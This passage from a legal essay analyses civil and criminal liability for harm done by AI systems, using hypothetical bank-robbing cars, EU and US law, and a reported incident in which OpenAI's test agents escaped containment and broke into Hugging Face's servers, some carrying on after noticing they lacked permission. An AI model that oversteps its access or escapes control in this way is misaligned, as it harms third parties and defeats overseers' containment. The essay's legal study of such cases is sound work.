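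Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on the maker's servers. The developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. Information, such as an e-book or bare source code, isn't a product. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. This is close to the consumer-expectation test, but the word "entitled" largely fixes the weakness described above. A court asks what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a run of robberies in the news shouldn't lower the standard. The claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design, but the existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect.

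#### Learning after the sale

Suppose a car is harmless when it leaves the factory but learns, over thousands of errands, that robbing a bank is quicker than queueing. A maker can normally defend itself by showing that a defect developed after the sale, but not when the defect comes from software under its control, and a maker that can still send updates has control. In the recitals, which explain the directive's aims, the European Parliament and Council add that a manufacturer that gives a product the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This weakens the argument that nobody expected the robbery, which is the maker's best argument elsewhere.

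A product also counts as being put on the market again when learning or an update substantially changes it. A car sold in 2025 that learned to rob in 2027 might therefore come under the new rules.

#### Easier proof

Suppose the robber car breaks a teller's arm. She would have trouble explaining how a neural network came to rob her bank, so the directive lets courts presume a defect in certain situations, unless the maker proves otherwise:

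- The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

If the case's technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the teller only has to show that a defect is likely. She doesn't have to explain the AI system's inner workings.

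Any argument by the maker that a car hasn't malfunctioned if it works as trained seems weak, because the public judges a malfunction by what a car is for and doesn't know how the gym awarded points. Even if a court accepted the argument, the teller could ask for the gym's records, and the maker would have to hand them over or face a presumption that the car was defective.

#### Defects nobody could have discovered

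A maker is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the product was under the maker's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the maker's own ignorance is not a defense. The robber car's maker could have found the defect by simulating enough errands.

The surprise car's maker has a better chance with this defence. Its chance is still worse than in negligence, because the defence seems to depend on whether a test could have found the defect, whatever the test would have cost. Member states may also remove the defence for particular kinds of product when the public interest justifies it.

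#### Drivers and prototypes

The hopeful driver's act doesn't reduce what the maker owes the injured person. When a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the maker remains liable for all of it, and would then have to claim against the driver under national law.

The escaped car probably falls outside the directive, because a maker isn't liable for a product it neither placed on the market nor put into service. A claimant could reply that "putting into service" includes a first use in the course of a commercial activity, and that a company's testing of its next product is a commercial activity.

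### What the bank could claim

The directive makes claims easier to prove, but it barely helps the bank, because only human beings can claim under it. They can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. Purely financial loss and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves.

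| Loss in the robbery | American product claim | Claim under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A teller's broken arm | Yes, by the teller | Yes, by the teller |
| The bank's vault door, smashed | Yes | No |
| The bank's banknotes, taken | Probably | No |
| $100,000 that a teller wires out | Doubtful | No |
| A customer's necklace, taken from a deposit box | Probably | Doubtful, since theft may not count as damage or destruction |
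| A customer's private photos, wiped | Unclear | Yes, unless the customer can restore them free of charge |
| Customers' records, copied | Doubtful | No, though data protection law may help |
| The sandwich shop's lost sales | No | No |

The American column assumes that the court finds a defect, and its less certain entries could differ from state to state.

In Europe the bank has two other options. If it compensates the injured teller, and the law or a contract transfers her rights to the bank, it can bring her claim. That would recover what it paid for her injury but not the stolen cash. To recover the cash, it would have to sue under national fault law, which the directive leaves in place, and prove that the maker was careless.

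## Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The bank can win compensation without proving that anyone at the carmaker wanted a robbery. A prosecutor usually has to prove more than the bank does, because ordinary carelessness is rarely a crime.

### What the maker intended

The maker of the robber car might have intended any of three things:

- that the car learn to rob banks
- that testers use the skill on banks that have agreed
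- that the car rob a bank that hasn't agreed

The company intended the car's learning and the tests but, by stipulation, not the real robbery. A company can train its car to rob banks without intending it to rob one, just as a judo teacher can train students to throw people without intending them to throw anyone in the street.

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state criminal laws, treats a conditional purpose as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the offence exists to prevent. A gunman who means to shoot only if the cashier resists therefore has a purpose to kill. The carmaker's purpose of running such tests isn't a purpose to rob, even if a prosecutor might call it a purpose of robbing banks that agree, because a bank that consents loses nothing against its will.

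### Four levels of fault

The code ranks four mental states. When the crime involves a result, such as a bank losing its money, they work like this:

- Purpose: causing the result is the person's "conscious object".
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is "practically certain".
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it.
- Negligence: the person should be aware of such a risk, whether or not they are.

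Criminal recklessness and criminal negligence both require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so criminal negligence is harder to prove than civil negligence. A company that skips a $2 million precaution against $2.1 million in expected losses is negligent under the Hand formula, but its conduct is hardly a gross deviation.

| Version | Did the maker intend a real robbery? | Did it know one would happen? | Was it reckless? | Was it criminally negligent? |
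|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getaway car | No | Only that some robber will use some car | No, because selling ordinary cars is justified | No |
| Tester's car | No | No, if testers keep to banks that agree | Only if it ignored a known risk to other banks | Only if it overlooked an obvious one |
| Robber car | No | Disputed | Probably, if anyone there thought about errands | Very likely, even if nobody did |
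| Surprise car | No | No | Not without a warning sign | Perhaps, if it skipped obvious tests |
| Escaped car | No | Probably not | Depends on what it knew about its containment | Depends on how weak the containment was |

Suppose engineers at the robber car's maker suspect that the car still has the habit outside the gym, and a manager cancels the errand tests so that nobody finds out. Under the code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists is treated as knowing it, unless they actually believe otherwise. The company would then count as knowing that its car had the habit. This rule covers existing facts but not future results, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that the company was practically certain that a robbery would happen.

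### Some bank, but no particular bank

The maker of the earlier fleet can expect about 200 robberies a year from 20 million trips, and the chance of none is negligible. But if the trips are spread evenly over 50,000 branches, any one branch has only about a 0.4% chance of a robbery that year. A single car that goes to the bank 500 times in its life has about a 0.5% chance of ever committing a robbery.

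The maker is practically certain that at least one of its cars will rob a bank, but fairly confident that the next car it sells won't. The code defines knowledge by the results of a person's "conduct", so whether the maker knows it will cause a robbery depends on whether "conduct" means one sale or a year of sales.

American civil courts have faced a similar question, because someone can commit an intentional tort by acting while substantially certain of the result. In 1985 Washington's highest court held that the owner of a copper smelter had the intent needed for trespass when metal particles from its chimney settled on a couple's land four miles away. The company knew the particles had to come down on somebody. In 1997 a federal court in Maryland rejected a battery claim against a cigarette manufacturer by a lorry driver who blamed his lung cancer on a colleague's smoking. The manufacturer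 knew that smoke would reach some non-smokers, but the court required knowledge that it would reach a particular one. The American Law Institute's later summary of tort law is closer to the Maryland decision, and would limit substantial certainty to a particular victim or a small group in one place.

Philosophers disagree about whether statistical knowledge is enough because either answer has an embarrassing consequence. A company that digs a long enough tunnel can be practically certain that somebody will die in the work. If statistical knowledge were enough, the company would be killing people knowingly, which is murder under the code, and hardly anybody believes that. But someone who puts one poisoned jar on a supermarket shelf also has no idea who will buy it, and each shopper's risk is tiny, yet it would be absurd to say that the poisoner didn't know somebody would die.

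Not knowing who the victim will be therefore can't be what excuses the tunnel company. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons has offered a qualified defence of treating statistical knowledge of harm as less culpable than knowledge that a particular person will be harmed. A simpler explanation is that the tunnel is worth its risks and the company took care, while the poisoner has no such excuse. On that explanation, the carmaker is close to the poisoner, because it knows about the 200 robberies and selling the skill to families does nothing to justify them.

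This is still a poor reason to say that the maker knowingly committed robbery. The code's definition of knowledge doesn't test whether the risk was justified, so a court that counted statistical knowledge would have to find that the tunnel company acted knowingly, as well as the carmaker, unless the tunnel company had a separate defence. Recklessness does include that test. It also has a counting problem, since one in 100,000 hardly sounds like a substantial risk, but a court can weigh the size of the risk against the reason for taking it. Recklessness is therefore the better standard for harm that is certain in total but unlikely on any one occasion.

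### Double effect

The maker has a more principled way to say that it never wanted a robbery. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, is about harms that a person foresees but doesn't aim at. In its usual modern form, causing such a harm is permissible if four conditions hold:

1. The act isn't wrong in itself.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the harm.
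3. The harm isn't the means to the good effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the harm.

The standard example compares two bomber pilots. One attacks a weapons factory and foresees that some people living nearby will die. The other attacks the same number of people to terrify the country into surrender. If everyone in the neighbourhood survived, the pilot who bombed the factory would be relieved, whereas the terror bomber would have failed.

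By that test, the maker does well on intention and means. It would be glad if no car it sold ever robbed a bank, because it earns nothing from the robberies. It does badly on justification, because selling the robber car for errands saved it $2 million and did nothing for security testing. The political philosopher Michael Walzer would add that a person who foresees harm to bystanders must also try to reduce it, even at some sacrifice. On the plainest reading of the story, the maker didn't try to reduce the harm.

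Some philosophers reject the doctrine. T. M. Scanlon argues that a person's intentions usually matter to how we judge the person, not to whether the act was permissible. The bank might agree, since it lost its money either way. But a criminal court has to decide how much blame a defendant deserves, so it has more reason than the bank to care that the company didn't intend the robbery.

### A robbery without a robber

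Robbery is roughly theft by force or threats, and theft requires a purpose of depriving the owner. The unaware driver and the maker both lacked that purpose, and a court can't convict a car, so nobody is guilty of robbery even though there has plainly been one in the ordinary sense.

Krook reaches the same result for the pyramid scheme. Neither the developer nor the user has criminal intent, and the people the AI agent hires to help are liable only if they know what they are part of. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, call this a "Hard AI Crime", where a machine has in effect committed a crime and nobody can identify a person who acted with criminal fault. They begin with the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend at an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The Swiss police seized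 the program and its purchases, and later returned everything but the drugs.

That case was fairly easy, because people had set the program loose on a black market. In Abbott and Sarch's harder example, an imaginary program that buys class supplies for Harvard students learns from online discussions to order radioactive material, and students die. If the programmers took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the purchase, no person is guilty.

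The surprise car fits that description. The robber car doesn't quite fit, because its maker was at fault, though that fault fell short of the mental state this crime requires. If the car kills a teller, a prosecutor can consider reckless homicide, which Abbott and Sarch think would apply to developers who foresaw a substantial and unjustified risk of death. If the car only takes $100,000, the prosecutor may have nothing to charge, even though the company's state of mind is the same, because reckless theft is not ordinarily a crime. Abbott and Sarch suggest that legislatures could create reckless or negligent offences for other harms, including theft.

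They also consider crimes in which a person who commits a smaller offence is responsible for a worse result that they didn't foresee. A burglar who startles a homeowner into a fatal heart attack may be guilty of murder. Hackers who accidentally shut down a power grid while using AI to drain a fund could face a similar charge if a legislature created one. The carmaker would not be liable this way either, unless selling the car was itself a crime.

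### How reckless a company has to be

Prosecutors have occasionally tried to convict companies over dangerous products. Just Security recounts that Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that its executives knew about a design flaw and left it unfixed to save money. The jury acquitted the company. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part. They charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

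Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. People repeatedly warned her that the dogs were dangerous, and the dogs had threatened people and other dogs or got out of control about 30 times. She still walked them without muzzles, and they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), California's Supreme Court clarified that the charge requires awareness of endangering another person's life, but not knowledge that death is highly probable.

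When the maker launches the robber car, its position is close to Ford's in the Pinto case. It has the gym's records and a cheap way to remove the danger, but no robbery has happened yet. If it keeps selling the same car after 30 robberies, its position is much closer to Knoller's, at least if tellers and customers are in danger of being killed. The Pinto verdict suggests that jurors don't easily see a product decision as a crime, even when people have died.

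### The car as an innocent agent

Mukherjee and Chang call an AI system "the quintessential 'innocent agent'" because it can carry out a sophisticated plan but can't have a guilty mind. Innocent agency fits the hopeful driver, as it fit the husband whose wife passed on his poisoned apple.

The innocent agent doctrine doesn't fit the maker because, according to Abbott and Sarch, it requires intent, or at least knowledge, that the innocent agent will cause the forbidden result. A court can hold the husband responsible for what his wife did because he already had the guilty mind that murder requires. The company behind the car wanted to sell security tests. Even a prosecutor who won the argument about statistical knowledge would have to prove that the company had the purpose that theft requires.

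### Aiding and abetting

Secondary liability needs a criminal to help, so the maker faces it only when the driver is hoping for a robbery.

Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it difficult to prove that a company aided someone else's wrongdoing. Both were civil suits, but the Court relied on principles from criminal law. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. The Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" and found that the relatives hadn't alleged it. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gunmakers of aiding illegal sales that armed drug cartels. The Court ruled unanimously for the gunmakers. It held that knowing some dealers break the law, and doing little to stop them,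 wasn't enough without a plausible claim that the companies wanted the illegal sales to succeed.

Just Security makes a similar distinction between two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited advertisements for prostitution to hide what they were selling and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own rules. Three of its officers were convicted at trial and two others pleaded guilty. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like any other customer. The government dropped the case four days into the trial. Just Security attributes the difference to how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company had built its business around them.

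The robber car gives a mixed result on these factors. The help is about as detailed as it can be, since the car does the entire robbery, but the maker sells the same car to everybody, and its business is errands and tests. The company serves a hopeful driver roughly as FedEx served an illegal pharmacy, so a conviction seems unlikely unless the company learned what a particular customer was planning and sold the car anyway. Even then, Abbott and Sarch read the law as accepting knowledge of the other person's crime, while according to Just Security, knowledge alone generally isn't enough.

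### Finding the company's mind

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute its employees' intent to it. Since *New York Central v. United States* (1909), an American corporation can be guilty of a federal crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If a manager at the carmaker had secretly hoped for robberies and designed the car accordingly, the company could be held responsible for that intent, but the story includes no such manager.

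Some courts also add together what different employees know. Suppose the engineers know that the car tends to rob a bank whenever someone asks it for cash, and the sales team knows that thousands of buyers will ask it for cash, but no one knows both facts. A court that follows *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) could treat the company as knowing both, so it couldn't escape liability by keeping its departments apart. However, this method establishes only knowledge. If none of the employees wants a robbery, combining what they know doesn't show that the company wants one.

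Just Security raises the possibility that courts will one day ask whether an AI system acted within the scope of its "employment". If the car were an employee, the maker could reasonably argue that it acted outside that scope, because it stole to benefit its passenger, not the company.

### Reading intent from the machine

If no person intended the robbery, perhaps the car did, in a sense the law could use. Abbott and Sarch borrow a test from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes intention by how it guides behavior. Someone who intends a result, rather than merely foreseeing it, watches for signs of success or failure and adjusts to make the result more likely. One can apply this test to a machine without deciding whether it has experiences.

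The robber car would probably pass a test for intent. If the teller locks the drawer, the car tries the vault, and if the vault is shut, it looks for the key. It also takes the money in order to give its passenger cash, and Abbott and Sarch note that harm intended as a means counts as purposeful. For example, killing a relative to inherit is murder even if the killer doesn't care about the death itself. The robbery is therefore a means to the car's goal but a side effect of the maker's business. If a court attributed the car's aims to its maker, it would treat harm the company at most foresaw as harm the company did on purpose.

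Abbott and Sarch developed the test to see whether a court could coherently convict an AI system, and decided that it could but shouldn't. A conviction would require giving the system some form of legal personality, which might encourage people to treat machines as their equals and lead to further rights for machines over time. They prefer modest new criminal offences that apply to people, and more civil liability.

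Mukherjee and Chang use a system's aims as evidence against its developer. They treat the reward function, or scoring rule, as something like a written company policy. If a developer rewards a system for getting around copyright protection, that is direct evidence of intent to infringe. If the developer rewards "user engagement at all costs" and the system produces harmful material, that suggests recklessness or negligence.

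Looking for evidence of intent in the reward function is sensible, but it could easily mislead a court into thinking that the maker of the robber car intended to rob banks. The maker rewarded the car for taking cash out of banks in a simulation, which proves only that the company wanted the car to succeed there. The reward is excellent evidence that the company intended the car to have the skill, but weak evidence that it intended a real robbery. Messages about who would buy the car, and what the company expected buyers to ask for, would reveal more.

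Mukherjee and Chang would also treat developers as knowing about risks that appear in their training data, although they leave courts to decide how far this should extend. Courts would have to apply the idea narrowly. Training data drawn from much of the internet includes descriptions of nearly every crime, so a broad version would treat every developer as knowing about every risk.

### The hacking statute and the Hugging Face break-in

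The main American computer crime is unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The mental state it requires differs from clause to clause, so the official text on govinfo is worth reading closely.

| Clause | What the person must do | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | The person obtains information |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmit a program, code or command | The person intentionally causes damage |
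| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation | The person recklessly causes damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation | The access causes damage and loss |

Harm would be easy to prove in a case against OpenAI. Its agents obtained information from Hugging Face, which had to rebuild compromised machines. Damage includes any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or a system, according to the definition quoted in University of Illinois lecture slides. Intent would be harder to prove, because OpenAI meant its agents to break into practice targets, and there is no sign in the public accounts that anyone there meant them to enter Hugging Face.

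Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, think a prosecution is at least plausible. They rely on clause (a)(5)(B), which they say has a built-in recklessness standard. They argue that testing a highly capable model with its safeguards off and a restricted connection to the outside could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk.

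The recklessness in the statute's recklessness clause concerns the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The clause covers a burglar who breaks into an office on purpose and knocks over a server while looking for the safe, but not a dog owner who carelessly leaves a gate open, so that the dog gets into the office and knocks over the server. OpenAI looks more like the dog owner. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that victims could sue under the statute, but only people harmed "by reason of a violation" can do so, so a civil claim has the same problem.

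### What Robert Morris meant to do

Cohen and colleagues cite the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), a famous precedent about a program that did more than its author wanted. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. According to the court, he wanted to show that security on computer networks was weak. He designed the worm to spread widely and use little computing time, so that nobody would notice it.

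Morris designed the worm to check whether each computer already had a copy and to move on if it did. He worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them always report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would make this check, so copies piled up and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

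Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that "intentionally" in the version of the statute then in force applied only to the access. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Morris intended the break-ins, though not the crashes. He built the worm to guess passwords and exploit flaws in other people's software, and he sent it to computers where he had no account. It didn't matter that he hadn't picked out each victim, because someone who sets out to enter whatever computers he can reach intends to enter them. A carmaker, by contrast, isn't setting out to rob anyone, even if it foresees that its cars will be used in a few hundred robberies.

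The decision therefore weakens the case against OpenAI more than it supports it. The Second Circuit drew on a Senate report explaining why Congress had changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in a neighbouring clause. The Senate committee wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. A lab that carelessly lets its agents reach a stranger's servers seems very close to what the committee wanted to exclude.

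*Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the other case that Cohen and colleagues cite, follows the same pattern as *Morris*. Porsche allegedly damaged a customer's car by accident with a software update that it had sent intentionally.

### Whether OpenAI committed a crime

In Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, Joe Patrice finds every element of the offence in OpenAI's own announcement, including intent, because the models were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face. But he questions whose intent that was, since OpenAI hadn't told the models to attack Hugging Face and had tried to contain them, and removing safeguards is the usual way to measure hacking skill. He concludes that the company and its staff have a very good case that they aren't criminally responsible.

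Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a prosecution would succeed. In Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he says a company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. Under the code, this is nearly knowledge, and a company can be reckless about a risk that is well short of certain.

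Calo and Patrice seem right about the outcome, though the wording of the statute supports it better than OpenAI's degree of care does. OpenAI may well have been reckless. If many of the 80-odd losses of control that it reported to California came before July, a jury could find that it knew the risk. But even a jury that found OpenAI reckless could still have to acquit it on the clause that Cohen and colleagues rely on.

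A court could avoid this result by treating the agents' intent as the company's. Some of the agents noticed that they had no permission and carried on, which would be strong evidence of guilt if an employee had done it. But the rule in *New York Central*, which attributes employees' intent to their employer, was made for human staff who can be guilty themselves, and Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

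English law has much the same gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access, which OpenAI doesn't appear to have had. The law firm asks whether releasing a dangerous system recklessly or negligently should be a separate offence.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the US attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It may lead prosecutors to look harder at AI companies, but it can't change what prosecutors must prove. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons before weakening a safeguard, since a documented risk assessment can be a defence to recklessness. This is sound advice for a company with good reasons, but a memo in which the robber car's maker weighed the robberies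 against $2 million would prove that the maker had noticed the risk, which is otherwise the hardest part of recklessness to show.

Calo thinks that proving a similar incident was predictable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". But more warnings mostly turn negligence into recklessness, and the CFAA requires intentional access. Under the Model Penal Code, "intentionally" means purposely, so even a company that was practically certain its agent would break into some stranger's computer might not have intended the access. Some courts define intent more broadly to include practical certainty. In those courts, the maker of an agent that hacks strangers during ordinary errands would still be arguing about whether knowing that it will happen to somebody is enough.

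Abbott and Sarch propose a new "AI Abuse Act" that would punish malicious or reckless uses of AI and might also punish a failure to design, test, train and monitor a system responsibly. The robber car's maker could be guilty under such a law without being treated as if it had intended a bank robbery.

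## Liability without fault

The bank's claim is weakest against the maker of the surprise car, which trained its car only to drive and may have taken every reasonable care. Strict liability would help the bank here, because the maker couldn't avoid paying by showing that it had been careful. Product law already works somewhat like this for defects. Some lawyers and legislators want to go further and make AI companies pay for nearly any wrong their systems do to outsiders.

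### The goring ox

Chapter 21 of Exodus contains an early rule about property that acts by itself. If an ox gores someone to death, the community stones the ox and the owner goes free. If the ox had a habit of goring and the owner ignored a warning to keep it in, the owner must die too or pay a ransom.

If the victim is another man's ox, the two owners sell the live ox and split both the money and the carcass. But if the ox was already known to gore, its owner must replace the dead ox and gets only the carcass in return. Suppose each ox was worth 100 shekels and the carcass is worth 20, so the goring destroyed 80 shekels. Each owner loses 40 after a first goring, but the owner of an ox known to gore loses all 80.

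The owner of an ox with no record of goring bears half the loss it causes despite having done nothing wrong, which is a form of strict liability. An owner who knew the ox tended to gore bears the full loss. Someone in the August discussion thought the Hugging Face break-in belonged in the second category, and compared OpenAI to a farmer who fences in a bull known to gore, dares it to break out and walks away.

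### Tigers, dogs and trained cars

English and American judges later sorted animals by kind. Anyone who keeps a tiger pays for the harm it does, no matter how tame it seemed or how strong the cage was. In a 1957 English case, a well-trained circus elephant took fright at a small dog and knocked down a booth with a woman inside. The circus had to pay, because elephants as a kind are dangerous.

The keeper of a dog or a cow is strictly liable for harm it does only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. Otherwise the victim has to prove negligence. Americans call this the one-bite rule, although a history of lunging at people may be enough without an earlier bite. Many states have replaced the rule for dogs, and California makes the owner pay even for a first bite.

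The robber car is most like a dog with a known vice. The tiger rule seems wrong for cars, which are generally useful and don't rob people. But this car has a tendency that other cars lack, and its maker has more reason to know about it than most dog owners do, because the maker trained the car to have it. The maker could argue that it knew of the habit only inside the gym, but that defense is no better here than in negligence, since someone who had trained a dog to attack padded volunteers could say much the same.

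The surprise car is like an ox that has never gored anyone. However, a farmer learns little about other oxen when one gores someone, whereas all surprise cars run the same software, so the first robbery gives the maker notice about every one of them. A one-bite rule should therefore excuse the maker only for the first robbery by any car in the fleet.

The animal rules also apply to whoever keeps the animal, not whoever bred or trained it. The keeper of a robber car is arguably the family that bought it, so the tiger rule would make the family liable even though they have never heard of BankRobberGym. The dog rule would not make the family liable, but it might not make the maker liable either, unless the maker's control over the software makes it a kind of keeper. The escaped car is an easier case because its maker is still its keeper.

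### Abnormally dangerous activities

In the 1860s John Rylands hired contractors to build a reservoir for his mill in Lancashire. The water burst into old mine shafts under the site and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords made him pay anyway. Under the rule, people who bring something onto their land that is likely to cause harm if it escapes are liable for the damage if it does, even if they were careful, at least if the use of the land is "non-natural".

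English courts have kept the rule narrow. In 1946 the House of Lords rejected a claim by an inspector hurt in an explosion inside a munitions factory, because nothing had escaped from the site. The escaped car would meet that requirement, but the robber car would not, because it left its maker's land through a sale.

American courts developed a broader rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities. The American Law Institute's second Restatement lists six factors for judges to weigh.

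| Factor in favour of strict liability | Robber car, sold for errands | Escaped car, still in testing |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Tiny per trip, near certain across a large fleet | Depends on the walls, but the car looks for gaps in them |
| The harm is likely to be great | Usually cash, occasionally a life | Much the same |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | No, because the maker can leave the skill out | Mostly yes, if anyone is to test the skill at all |
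| The activity is uncommon | Selling cars is common, but selling cars trained to rob isn't | Yes |
| The place is unsuitable | Yes, because towns are full of banks | Depends on how close the site is to real banks |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Yes, for the robbing skill | Doubtful, because the tests are useful |

The factor about care gives surprisingly little support for holding the robber car's maker strictly liable. In 1990 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, refused to apply strict liability to a chemical company whose toxic cargo had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Careful maintenance or inspection would have prevented the leak, so he thought negligence law was enough. He saw strict liability as most useful when care can't make an activity safe and the best remedy may be to move it or do less of it. The bank hardly needs strict liability against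 the robber car's maker because, on the plainest reading, the maker was careless.

The escaped car is a better candidate for liability without fault. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown weaknesses. A lab that can't find every weakness can still reduce the risk by running fewer tests or using machines that aren't connected to anything else.

The third Restatement's shorter test requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage. The physical harm requirement is a problem for hacking victims, who mostly lose data and staff time. "Common usage" roughly means what ordinary members of the community do. Driving qualifies, but blasting doesn't, even though builders do it routinely. Using AI agents is quickly becoming common, but few companies train them to break into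 computers. Much therefore depends on whether the court describes the activity as "making AI" or "training an attacker".

Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. He adds that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

### Weil's proposal

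In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the law should treat developing frontier AI like keeping a pet tiger or blasting with dynamite. A neighbour who loses a hand to the tiger can expect compensation even if the owner took precautions. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the two main shortcomings of current American law are that victims must prove negligence and that punitive damages are too hard to get.

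Punitive damages normally punish especially bad conduct, but Weil wants to use them because some disasters are too large for anyone to pay for. His example in *Noema* is an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance. Beyond the point of bankruptcy, a worse disaster costs the company nothing more, so the threat of compensation gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases, where the company can still pay, to charge it for the risk of a catastrophe.

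Suppose a design has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and its maker could pay at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the maker expects to pay only $1 million of it. If the same design also causes about 20 ordinary break-ins a year, a court could make the maker pay the remaining $99 million by adding $4.95 million to each award.

A court would struggle to estimate the 1-in-10,000 figure, and the rest of the calculation depends on it. The extra award may also be unconstitutional. If an ordinary break-in does $50,000 of damage, the extra award is 99 times the compensation, and the U.S. Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the compensation will be acceptable.

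A company might also suppress the small harms without reducing the large risk, for example with a filter that stops only petty break-ins. It would escape the punitive damages, and everyone else would lose the warning that the small harms would have given. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and answers that the formula should put heavy weight on how far preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That seems right in principle, though the court would have to estimate one more quantity that nobody can measure well.

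Other scholars have argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem, that AI companies impose risks on other people. His proposal adds little to the bank's case over $100,000 in cash, but it matters more for software, since a system that can get into a gym's bookings may also be able to get into a hospital's records.

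### Treating the system's act as the company's own

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, posted online soon after the Hugging Face break-in, proposes a more radical rule. Anyone who deploys an AI model would be legally responsible for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. Where the law requires intent, a court would look for it in the AI. The rule would apply to criminal as well as civil cases, so the law would treat OpenAI as if it had hacked Hugging Face. This would close the gap in the hacking statute, because the agents clearly meant to get in.

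The best objection in the replies compared an AI system to a dog. If a dog bites someone, its owner should pay for the stitches, but it would be "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim on purpose. The proposal's author answered that an AI system is more like an employee than a dog. Another commenter pointed out that prosecutors rarely charge a company over one employee's misconduct, so the employee comparison supports the proposal less than its author wants.

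The employee comparison also has a technical problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* notes that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort, and that existing law gives an AI system no duties to breach. A legislature could solve this by making the test whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort.

The proposal works badly for the robber car because it targets whoever deploys the system. Under one of its examples, a private person who runs a downloaded model at home is responsible for everything it does. If the car's software runs inside the car, then the unaware driver may be the deployer and so guilty of bank robbery. If the same software runs on the maker's servers, the maker is guilty instead. Nothing about the blame seems to depend on where the computer is. (The author would be more lenient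 with individuals, but leaves the details for later.)

The proposal is much more reasonable as a rule about compensation. Krook takes a middle position and suggests strict liability offences for developers whose agents escape their control and create risks to society as a whole. Krook bases these offences on the law on chemical releases into air and water, which also fits the escaped car better than the robber car.

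### Would makers take less care?

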